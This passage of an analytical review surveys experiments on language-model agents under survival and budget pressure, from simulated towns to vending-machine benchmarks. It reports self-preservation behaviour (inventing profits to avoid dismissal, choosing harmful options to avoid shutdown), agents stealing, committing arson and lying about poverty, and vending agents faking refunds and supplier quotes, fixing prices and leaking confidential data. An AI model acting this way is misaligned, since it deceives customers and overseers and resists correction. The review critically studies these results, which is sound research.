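| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died within 4 days |
| Mixture of the four | 352 | 3 survived |

Some agents did not seem to have a strong survival instinct. The GPT-5-mini agents discussed plans to cooperate but did not do the work that would have earned them energy, much like the robots that planned meals instead of eating. One Gemini agent in the mixed town cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

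The crimes are harder to interpret because all the towns had the same rules and starting conditions. The comparison shows differences between models, but not whether hunger caused any of the crimes. Agents' behavior also depended on which other models shared their town. According to Huxiu, Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but turned to theft and intimidation in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues also report that the same model behaved differently in the mixed town.

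Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, reports that the company ran each configuration several times with similar overall results, but that the published figures come from one representative run.

### Threats of dismissal and shutdown

Other researchers look for self-preservation by threatening a model with replacement instead of giving it an energy store. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models prepare a company's annual reports and warned them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported accurately in two profitable years. By the third year of losses, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each invented a profit in four runs out of five, and a Qwen3 model did so in two. The models had no losses to hide in the profitable years, so this comparison alone cannot show whether they invented profits to avoid dismissal or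 to please the board with good results.

Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 dilemmas in which they could accept shutdown or save themselves by harmful means. Each model had to write one thought for users to see and an "inner" thought that would stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5% and 2.9%. GPT-5-Chat's gap may reflect the format more than a concealed motive, because asking a model for a secret thought encourages it to write a character with something to hide.

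Language models can learn self-preserving talk by imitation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In later conversations of up to eight turns, the models argued against being replaced. This result does not show that ordinary training teaches such talk.

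*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a cleverer test, in which a model sees the same performance figures twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the candidate to replace it. A model that judges only by the figures should recommend the same system both times. Models reversed their recommendations most often when the two systems performed almost equally well, which made a biased choice easiest to justify. Even in this test, a model may only be arguing for the role it was given. The same method would suit the two starving agents. A model could decide for one of them and then advise on the dispute as an outsider, using identical numbers.

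*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) concludes that no experiment has shown a survival drive comparable to an animal's, but argues that self-preserving behaviour can arise as a side effect of pursuing other goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two prominent studies of self-preservation and rates their evidence as weakly positive, with role-play and instruction-following still possible explanations. Those two studies confront models with an immediate threat and don't test whether a model gathers resources or takes precautions long before it is in danger.

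## Language models in groups where thinking or time costs energy

In most of the survival worlds described so far, a language model could reason for as long as it liked without using any of its agent's energy. In *The Energy Society*, published in July 2026, every token an agent generates uses energy, so thinking a problem through can use more energy than the answer brings in. In Emergence World, an agent's energy keeps falling whatever the agent does. In both experiments, agents live in groups whose members can support or undermine one another.

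### The price of thinking

*The Energy Society* has five agents, each run by a small open model, and lasts up to 30 rounds, or "days". Each time an agent uses its model, it pays

cost = 0.015 × tokens generated × √(model size)

where size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, in billions. Generating 2,000 tokens costs 60 units of energy for a model of size 4 and 90 for a model of size 9.

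Each day, an agent first recommends an action to every member of the group, including itself. It then chooses its own action and, if it has chosen a job, tries to do it. It spends energy on the tokens in all three steps. The jobs are multiple-choice exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on their difficulty. Instead of working, an agent can donate energy or do nothing.

The researchers ran each experiment five times with a selfish goal and five times with a shared one. The main difference was one sentence in the prompt, which told agents to maximise either their own energy or the total energy of all agents. Since both prompts also asked agents to survive, the experiment cannot show whether they would have tried to without being told. The baseline results were:

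| Model and size | Days active, selfish goal | Days active, shared goal | Earned per unit spent, selfish | Earned per unit spent, shared | Actions that were donations, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B (4) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5 (4) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 13% |
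| Qwen3.5 (9) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0% |

The two larger models shut down in every run under both goals. With the selfish goal, the largest used an average of 451 units a day, so on a typical day it lost about 250 units even if it answered an easy question correctly. It was the least likely of the five models to try hard questions, although the mathematics of survival suggests that an agent in this position should take more risks. Across all the selfish-goal experiments, 47% of its attempts were at easy questions, but that figure includes runs in which tokens used less energy and a correct answer to an easy question gave a net gain.

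The larger models have only 8 or 9 billion parameters, which is still small for a language model. Both belong to Alibaba's Qwen series, while two of the three smaller models do not, so differences between the two groups could be due to model family as well as size. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Qwen3.5, but that is only one pair.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the size penalty, so every model lost 0.015 units per token. No agent shut down under either goal. With the selfish goal, the larger Qwen3.5 still used 153 units a day, or about 10,000 tokens, while the smaller Qwen3.5 used about 4,700 tokens.

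Removing the penalty also cut the energy deducted per token by at least half for every agent, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size. Suppose every agent had instead spent 0.03 units per token, as the smaller models did in the baseline, and had behaved in the same way. Each agent would have earned half as much per unit spent as it did in the experiment. The three smaller models would still have earned enough to replace what they spent, but the larger two would have earned only about 0.87 and 0.76 units for each unit spent. Those two would still have run down their stores, mainly because they generated so many tokens, though more slowly than in the baseline.

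### Donations that lost energy

No agent donated in the baseline runs with the selfish goal. With the shared goal, agents donated often, mostly to revive the two larger models, which received 59 donations over the five runs. No other agent received more than three. Donors sometimes shut down as a result. The Gemma agent, which never shut down under the selfish goal, did so in two of the five runs under the shared goal, and the smaller Qwen3.5 agent did so in one.

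*The Energy Society* describes this as cooperation turning into self-sacrifice. The donations were probably also a mistake. A donation moves energy from one agent to another, so it raises the group's total only if the recipient then earns more than it spends. The largest model earned about 36 units for every 100 it spent, so a group that wanted the highest total should have left it switched off. The agents had some evidence of this, since they could see one another's energy levels and recent results.

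Multiplying the reported averages suggests that the five agents together earned roughly a fifth less from jobs under the shared goal than under the selfish one. Donors lost working days because an agent can take only one action a day, and donating uses it. The fall in donors' earnings per unit of energy spent looks worse than it was, because the measure appears to count energy given away as spent but does not count energy received as earned.

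The trained agents in Yoshida and Man's experiments began to share food when their reward included their partner's hunger. Here, a sentence in the prompt had a similar effect without training. The language-model agents may have acted as they expected a cooperative team member to act, without working out whether a rescue would be worthwhile. The prompt's emphasis on survival may also have led them to treat keeping everyone active as part of the goal.

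The agents donated almost entirely to rescue one another. When tokens used little enough energy for every agent to stay active, none donated under either goal.

### Discussion, memory and fewer jobs

The researchers then changed other parts of the baseline one at a time. The first three columns of figures below are for the selfish goal, and the last is for the shared goal.

| Version | Days active, Qwen3 (8) | Days active, Qwen3.5 (9) | Attempts at hard questions | Gemma's actions that were donations |
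|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.0 | 5.2 | 38% | 29% |
| No size penalty | 30.0 | 30.0 | 38% | 0% |
| No discussion | 27.2 | 15.6 | 20% | 13% |
| No memory | 15.2 | 12.6 | 57% | 16% |
| Half as many questions | 9.2 | 7.2 | 33% | 24% |

Without discussion, agents more often chose the same question as another agent. These collisions rose from about 13 to 21 per run under the selfish goal, and from about 9 to 21 under the shared goal. Agents also stayed active longer, which gave them more chances to collide, so the lack of coordination explains only part of the increase.

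The discussions nevertheless seem to have used more energy than they saved. Under the selfish goal, four of the five agents earned more per unit spent without discussion, and the largest model's spending fell by about half, to 222 units a day. A shorter discussion might have prevented most of the collisions with less energy, but the researchers did not test one.

When agents had no record of earlier days, they attempted many more hard questions. Without a record of yesterday's failure, an agent may well choose the same kind of question today. Results also varied more between runs. With the selfish goal, the Gemma agent shut down in one run, and the 8-billion-parameter model survived one run to the end. Neither happened in the baseline.

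Halving the number of questions from 12 a day to 6 did little harm, and all three smaller agents still survived every run with the selfish goal. But this scarcity was mild, since six questions are enough for each of the five agents to have one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the agents would behave if there were fewer questions than agents.

Agents with the selfish goal almost never donated. Donations made up about 1% of one agent's actions in the version without discussion and 1% of another's in the version without memory, or one or two donations in each case. Each version was run only five times, so most of the smaller differences could be chance. The difference in donations between the two goals is much less likely to be chance, because it appeared in every version in which agents shut down.

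### Sabotage without a motive

In the last experiment, an agent could spend 10 units to make one of the day's questions worthless to anyone who answered it. Agents did this four times across all runs. All four were actions by the 8-billion-parameter model with the selfish goal, and they made up 8% of its actions.

A selfish agent had almost nothing to gain from sabotage, so this result is weak evidence of restraint, even beside the attacks in some two-agent tests. Sabotage used up the day's action, so the saboteur could not work, and it transferred no energy. The agents' goal in the prompt was to maximise their own energy, and a rival's loss does not add to it. Theft would have been a better test, because a thief gains what the victim loses.

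The discussions gave agents a way to gain an advantage with less energy. Agents with the selfish goal more often recommended the same question to several others while planning to do something else themselves. If the others had followed this advice, they would have had to split one reward and would have left the adviser's own question alone. Selfish agents also sometimes recommended that others donate to them. The researchers counted the recommendations but did not establish the agents' intent, and bad advice can also come from poor planning.

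### Threats that led to order and to insults

*The Energy Society* cites two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about survival pressure. In one, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the pressure led to cooperation. Nine agents, each starting with 2 units of food and 10 of land, could farm, trade or rob one another. At first they robbed one another freely, but later they submitted to a single powerful agent, expecting its protection in return, and traded peacefully. Dai and colleagues compare this with Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a violent "state of nature" by giving up some of their freedom to a sovereign.

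The experiment's design built in much of this result. The prompt gave agents a desire for peace and stability, based on the need for long-term survival, and a hope for social status. It also assigned each agent levels of aggressiveness and greed. The models' training data very likely included writing about Hobbes. Every agent was under pressure to survive, so the main result cannot show that this pressure caused the cooperation. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

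Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, did compare groups with and without a threat. Four models that were among the strongest of mid-2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on a task together over several rounds. In one version, the prompt said that there could be only one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". The four-agent groups got these results:

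| Task and measure of quality | No threat | Threat | Threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search questions, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Open research questions, factual accuracy | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays, factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Under threat, the models boasted more, used more inflammatory language and criticised one another more harshly. These changes were largest in tasks without a single correct answer, where a model cannot win by being right. The share of debates that drifted off topic rose from 15% to 81% in the persuasion task but fell slightly for the research questions.

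A judge that gave fair, task-focused comments after each round reduced hostility in all three tasks. It also improved factual accuracy in the two open-ended tasks, but halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that its comments made the debaters agree too soon and discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires.

These agents had no energy store, and the prompt introduced the threat of removal together with the rule that only one could win. The drop in quality may therefore have come more from the contest than from concern about survival. This could also explain why the two studies' results differ, since farmers can all eat if they stop robbing one another, but a debater gains nothing from helping a rival when only one can win. To separate the two causes, researchers could threaten to remove every debater unless the group reached a good answer.

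### How agents earned energy in Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues built a much richer world for their five towns, with more than 40 locations and over 120 actions, and ran it from late March to mid-April 2026. The prompt included a warning in capital letters that agents would die if their energy reached zero. To recharge, an agent had to go home and spend credits, the town's currency.

Each agent started with three credits. Every few days, agents presented their recent achievements, and the others voted on who deserved more credits. Agents could also give credits away or steal them. An agent's income depended heavily on what other agents thought of it, whereas an agent in *The Energy Society* could support itself by answering questions.

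Besides the crimes and deaths already described, Akkil and colleagues measured how often agents lied about being poor and how many credits they gave away:

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes per 100 actions | Proven false claims of poverty | Credits given per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 3 | 1.40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 4 | not given |
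| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | not given |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4 | 7 | 4.44 |

The GPT-5-mini agents followed the rules but still failed to look after themselves. They never voted on a proposal, and at least three of them visited the same building in fewer than a quarter of cases. Many actions were available only at particular places, so by exploring so little they may have missed ways to earn credits.

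Gemini's town survived despite having the highest crime rate, so a town could last without being peaceful. Generosity does not explain survival either, since Claude's agents gave away fewer credits than agents in the other two towns with survivors, and agents in the mixed town gave away the most but seven of them died. The survivor counts do not distinguish agents that ran out of energy from any that the others voted to remove.

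### Lies about being poor

Claude's town had no recorded crimes but the largest number of proven lies about money. An agent would tell others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, while the town's accounts showed that it still had some. The rules prohibited deception, but the crime count covered only special actions such as punching and stealing, so it left out lies told in ordinary speech.

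These 18 lies do not show that Claude's agents were the least honest. A lie told to five agents counted as five, and the researchers' classifier flagged 29 messages in Claude's town as deceptive, all from about six episodes. Claude's town also lasted the full 15 days. Grok's agents told four such lies in a town that survived for about four days, a similar daily rate. The classifier, a Gemini model, probably missed subtler lies in every town.

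One of Grok's agents announced that it had no energy, was dying and needed one credit, although it already had about 15 and never used them to recharge. An agent lying strategically would have spent the credits it had. This one behaved more like the simulated robots that starved while they had food stored, which suggests that some agents made false pleas because they had lost track of their resources or were playing a desperate character.

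### How much of the crime was about energy?

Akkil and colleagues list the crimes each agent committed in the mixed town. Of the 237 crimes, 158 were violence or intimidation, 55 were arson and 24 were theft. Only theft could bring in credits to pay for energy, so about nine in ten of the crimes did not directly help the agent committing them survive.

The prompt gave agents another reason for violence. Besides energy, each agent had to keep up its "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, though it added that physical violence was a crime. The description of the arson action reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which gave each agent a villain to play. Akkil and colleagues say they included these actions to create moral dilemmas.

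Several roles also encouraged conflict. The "conflict mediator" was told to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontations, and the "intel specialist" was told to take what it could. Roles shaped peaceful behaviour too. In Claude's town, the resource strategist soon proposed a tax on inactive agents, and the town adopted it. The strategist's role description had told it to propose taxes and to make doing nothing expensive, so the tax was not emergent.

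Every town had the same prompts, so the wording cannot explain the differences between towns. Roles did not fully determine behaviour either. The mixed town's conflict mediator, which ran on Gemini, committed only three crimes, while two other Gemini agents committed 216 between them. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that these models respond differently to the same provocative prompts, but much weaker evidence about what they would do in a world without suggestions of violence.

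### Did bad company corrupt Claude?

The best-known claim about the mixed town is that Claude agents learned from their neighbours to commit crimes. Akkil and colleagues, in their announcement of the study, cite this as evidence that safety depends on the whole group of agents as well as on the individual model. The claim is based on three acts by one Claude agent, Kade. After another agent had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened that agent once and stole from it twice. These were the only offences recorded among the 8,168 actions that the two Claude agents took in the mixed town.

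Kade committed three crimes in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 actions in Claude's own town. If the three crimes had been spread at random over all 5,948 actions, they would all have fallen in the mixed town about a third of the time. The other nine agents in Claude's town also committed no crimes, which makes the contrast somewhat stronger. Even so, retaliating against an arsonist is different from gradually adopting the habits of one's neighbours.

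Grok agents changed far more, committing crimes in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Calmer neighbours may have given them fewer reasons to retaliate. But Grok controlled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, so the comparison partly reflects which roles it had.

### One run and a company's conclusions

Emergence AI published figures for only one run of each town, so readers cannot tell how often Grok's town would die out or Claude's would stay free of crime. Some of the figures also conflict. The company's announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the agent-by-agent list in the paper gives 237. That list attributes 28 fires to one agent, but another passage in the paper puts the number at 56.

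Akkil and colleagues say that they did not design the study to rank models, and that they used cheaper versions instead of each company's best. Some press reports still ranked the models, including Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. Neither that article nor Desmarais's Euronews report, *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, quotes an independent researcher on the experiment.

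*AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that the researchers believe the agents turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. Events in Grok's town do not fit this explanation well, because two agents were punching each other within hours of the start and another stole credits little more than an hour later.

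Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Verdict, a business news site, describes it as an agentic AI start-up and reports its call for stronger safeguards based on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that software stays within set limits. The experiment did not compare towns with and without such safeguards. Blocking the arson action would certainly have prevented the fires, but that was clear without a simulation.

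The company has released its prompts, settings and logs, so other researchers could test how energy affects the agents' behavior by making recharging free in some towns and leaving everything else unchanged. If agents stole and made false pleas because they were short of energy, both should become rarer, while the punching and arson might continue much as before.

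## Language models with spending limits and simulated businesses

People who use language-model agents can give them a fixed budget of tokens, time or money for each task. An agent that uses up its budget halfway through usually fails the whole task.

To avoid this, the agent has to track how much it has left, forecast how much the rest of the task will use, and stop or change its method in time. A program can supply the running total, but forecasting and stopping depend more on the agent's judgement.

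### Forecasting what a task will use

In BAGEN, published in June 2026, Lin and colleagues tested this judgement in GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models solved box-pushing puzzles, answered questions that needed several searches, fixed software bugs and managed a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks.

The researchers first recorded what each model used while doing its tasks without a limit. They then showed the model its record up to each step and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or answer that it could not finish within a set limit. For example, if an attempt used 2,000 tokens, 1,200 of them by the third step, then 800 remained. A forecast of 600 to 900 at that step would be right, and one of 300 to 500 would be too optimistic. This design tests only forecasting, because no model worked under a real limit.

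For every model on every task, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high. A model's strength was only weakly related to how well it forecast. On the search questions, Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but fewer of its ranges contained the true figure (23.1% against 36.5%).

The models also recognised failure late. In attempts that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget, and mostly changed their answer only in the last fifth. In the warehouse, their forecasts of total cost were often no better than extrapolating from average spending per turn, by which an agent that has spent $400 in 4 of 12 turns would spend another $800.

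Even late warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a program had ended each attempt as soon as the model called it impossible. This rule would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed attempts but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings would have been largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, which also gave the most false alarms.

After training on examples, the small model Qwen2.5-7B could tell feasible puzzles from impossible ones with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had this ability before the training. But accuracy can be high when one answer is nearly always right. The much larger Qwen3-235B solved only 7% of these puzzles, so a forecaster that always answered "impossible" would have been right about 93% of that model's attempts. Forecasting the amount was harder, and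 even after further training, only 47% of the small model's predicted ranges contained the true figure.

### Planning around prices

Two methods from 2026 leave less to the model's judgement. Both rely on the scaffold, the program around the model.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, studied agents that pay for each use of an online tool, such as a financial database. Their method, INTENT, checks every purchase in advance:

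1. The agent proposes a tool call and explains what it hopes to learn.
2. A separate model simulates the rest of the agent's plan, assuming that every call returns what the agent wants.
3. The scaffold divides the price of each call by its estimated chance of success, to allow for retries.
4. If the adjusted total exceeds the remaining budget, the scaffold blocks the call and shows the agent the projected plan, so that it can find a cheaper one.

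Suppose an agent has 50 units left and plans two calls, one priced at 10 units with a 50% chance of success and another at 32 units with an 80% chance. The scaffold divides each price by the chance of success, which gives 20 and 40. These total 60, so it rejects the plan, although the listed prices total only 42. Another setting can make the check stricter or more lenient.

Liu and colleagues ran 765 tasks with a budget of 50 units each and random tool prices between 5 and 50. They counted any task that went over budget as a failure. The success rates were:

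| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows nothing about prices | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Prompt gives prices and spending so far | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| Search that abandons any path over budget | 44.9% | 57.2% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% |

Agents with prices in their prompts still overspent in 33% of tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 12% with GPT-5 nano. Part of INTENT's advantage over these agents therefore comes from blocking calls that would exceed the budget. INTENT also used about three times as many tokens as they did. Its budget covers only the tools, so an agent that also had to pay for its tokens would benefit from INTENT only if the tools were expensive enough.

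Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, rationed searches instead. Their agent keeps several lines of enquiry open, like the branches of a tree. After each search, the same model scores how much the new information helped. The agent goes deeper if the search helped, tries something different if it did not, and writes an answer once the score is high enough. The scaffold picks the next branch at random, weighting each one by

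score^(1 / share of budget left)

With a full budget, the agent is twice as likely to choose a branch that scores 0.8 as one that scores 0.4, so it explores both. With a quarter of the budget left, the scores are raised to the fourth power, so the agent is 16 times as likely to choose the better branch. If the budget has nearly run out and the agent has no answer, the scaffold makes it answer from its best branch.

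Li and colleagues compared this tree search with making separate attempts until the budget ran out and taking the most common answer. With five searches per question, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, got 33.8% of answers exactly right using the tree and 19.4% using separate attempts. Separate attempts needed 20 searches to reach 33.4%. In a test with ten searches, the tree scored 38.8% with the changing exponent and 30.9% without it. A tree that chose branches purely at random scored 21.5%, compared with 26.8% for separate attempts.

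In both methods, the savings come mainly from the scaffold. The model supplies plans and, in the second method, scores, but the scaffold sets how much it may spend or determines where it searches next. Neither method changes the model that controls the agent, so the agent's low spending is not evidence that the model has learned to spend less.

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a batch of 2.6 to 5.6 million items to label and let them choose the method. The limit was 10 hours and 5 million tokens, or at most two tokens per item, so an agent had to find a method that used fewer tokens than labeling each item itself, such as writing a program or training a small model. It could check its remaining time and tokens at any point.

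Claude Opus 5 spent about $26 judging how well products matched shoppers' searches and kept 82% of its usual score. Labelling every item directly would have cost an estimated $17,273. The saving depended on the method the model chose. Most agents did less well, and 31 of 60 runs scored below the better of two small models trained by a fixed script with the same number of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse overall than GLM 5.3 Flash, although its runs cost about 14 times as much.

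### Running a vending machine

A business can refill its budget by selling things. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine, and charged them $2 a day. Both work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems and also has models run real vending machines.

The agent finds suppliers by searching the web, orders stock by email, sets prices, and tells a helper program to fill the machine and collect the cash. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

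The upkeep is low. An agent that did nothing would take 250 days to use up its $500, while the longest-running model, o3-mini, reached day 222. An agent could therefore run out of cash in that time only by spending it on other things, mainly stock. Each model had five runs, and one person played once for comparison:

| Player | Average final worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
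| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. Sonnet's average was high, but its results varied widely between runs. It made money in three of five runs and sold nothing in at least one.

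### Agents that misread their situation

Most of the breakdowns began with a small mistake about deliveries. A supplier's email gave an expected arrival date, and on that morning the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods sometimes didn't arrive until later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agent only had to wait, but many agents treated the error as a crisis.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also misread the rules, assuming it would fail after ten days without sales. It announced that it had closed the business, then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and emailed the FBI to report this as a cybercrime. It still had $476 at the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, though the goods had arrived, and eventually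 gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50.

So these agents had lost track of what they owned, like the simulated robots that starved beside their food, and were not actually poor. Running out of memory does not explain the failures well either. Across the models, the day sales stopped had almost no correlation (0.17) with the day the agent's memory filled up, and Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

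The set-up probably contributed to the dramatic wording. Whenever an agent stopped using its tools, the program told it to continue its mission. After many of these reminders, Gemini 2.0 Flash begged for something else to do, then began writing a third-person story about its own despair. In the story, the narrator noticed the date on a delivery email, and the agent went back to work and made some sales.

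### A robot that could not recharge

Andon Labs saw similar writing from a robot whose battery really was low. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) connected language models to a small wheeled robot and tested them on office errands such as delivering butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people steering the same robot averaged 95%.

During early development, the charging dock malfunctioned while Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlled the robot. The battery was at 19%, and the program kept repeating the instruction to dock. At first, the model responded sensibly, reporting the error and recommending that someone check the dock. After more than 20 failed attempts, it was writing pages of mock error messages, a therapy session for a robot with "docking anxiety" and a parody of a song from *Cats*. In one message, it wrote that the system had "achieved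 consciousness and chosen chaos".

The episode shows that a model can stop giving useful reports when it repeatedly receives the same impossible instruction, which is a practical problem in a robot that needs help. It does not show that the model feared losing power. The text is full of jokes and stock phrases from films about computers, and the vending agents produced similar outbursts while they still had money. To find out whether the battery mattered, researchers would have to repeat an equally impossible instruction, such as opening a locked door, with the battery full.

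Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the outburst in newer models, though Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

Inspired by the incident, the researchers tested whether a low battery would make a model break rules. They led models to believe that the battery was low and the charger was broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for confidential information on a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, perhaps without recognising that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text but revealed where the laptop was.

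Sharrock and colleagues don't describe a comparison with a full battery, so the models might have done the same without any threat. GPT-5 also said it would soon return to the dock to recharge, so it is doubtful that it was acting as if the charger were broken.

### Vending-Bench 2 and its Arena

The newer version of the vending test lasts a simulated year. According to the *Vending-Bench 2* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it adds hostile suppliers and other complications, and each model's score is an average over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the starting money, daily fee and ten-day rule are unchanged, that customers can ask for refunds, and that the score is now the final bank balance.

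According to the same summary, agents pay $100 per million output tokens and generate 60 to 100 million tokens per run. If both figures are right, tokens cost an agent $6,000 to $10,000 a year, compared with $730 for the daily fee. The starting $500 would then last only 17 to 27 days without sales, so going broke would be a much greater danger than in the first version.

Scores have risen quickly. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59 in February 2026, beating Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478.16. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in results Andon Labs released in late July. That figure seems to come from the Arena, a version in which several models run competing vending machines and can email one another, so it may not be comparable with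 the earlier scores.

Other researchers have built similar tests around online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), which covers vending machines at several sites, points out that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded. It can also hide how the agent made its money.

### Cartels, false quotes and missing refunds

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the aim of the game as "maximize money balance over time". That aim has no upper limit and does not mention honesty, and several models have cheated in pursuit of it.

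Opus 4.6 falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, it also falsely told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought only from them, and got a 40% discount. In the Arena, it persuaded three rival models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

Andon Labs found no cases of deception by Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. The model also formed fewer cartels than its predecessors, but it earned less. In June, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to the older tactics. Claude Fable 5 invented a rival supplier's quote to get a lower price, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

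NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* reports that, in separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about 10% of the time.

In the July contest, Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, says Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and, when the others agreed, cut its own price to $2.14. If customers bought 90 bottles a day and always chose the cheapest, three sellers charging $2.15 would each sell 30 bottles and make 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. A seller that dropped to $2.14 would sell all 90 and make 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 a day until the others responded.

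Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Opus 5 abandoned its deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell the other model for a week. It also ignored complaints that called for refunds but, unlike Opus 4.6, did not falsely promise to pay them.

Five days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two findings can both be true, because Anthropic used standard audits and Andon Labs ran a year-long contest in which models competed for profit. A model that recognises a simulation might also treat cheating as part of the game. TechFeed reports that Petersson does not find this reassuring, because nobody has established that models can reliably tell a test from real business.

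### The wish for profit and the threat of ruin

These agents had both a reason to make money and a rule that could end their business, so we cannot tell from their misconduct alone which one mattered. Backlund and Petersson varied the threat in the first Vending-Bench by changing the daily fee, using GPT-4o mini. When they removed the fee, sales did not rise. They observed that the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day, and suggested that it lacked the pressure of a regular cost. But agents also got stuck with the fee in place, and each setting had only five runs. When they raised the fee to $5, every run ended within 100 days, but a higher fee would shorten a business's life even if the agent's behaviour never changed.

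The threat is a poor explanation for much of the later misconduct. At the July prices, an agent could cover the daily fee by selling four bottles. Even with the reported token charges, an agent with $8,000 could go about nine months without a sale. At that point, an agent trying only to stay in business would have little reason to refuse a small refund, but one trying to maximise its balance would still gain by refusing. The threat could still matter in the first few weeks, when one bad order might use up most of the starting money.

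Neither the goal nor the threat makes cheating inevitable. Blockchain.News reported in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with "clean tactics", while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The article's source is Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. Both models played the same game, so the difference in behavior must come largely from the models.

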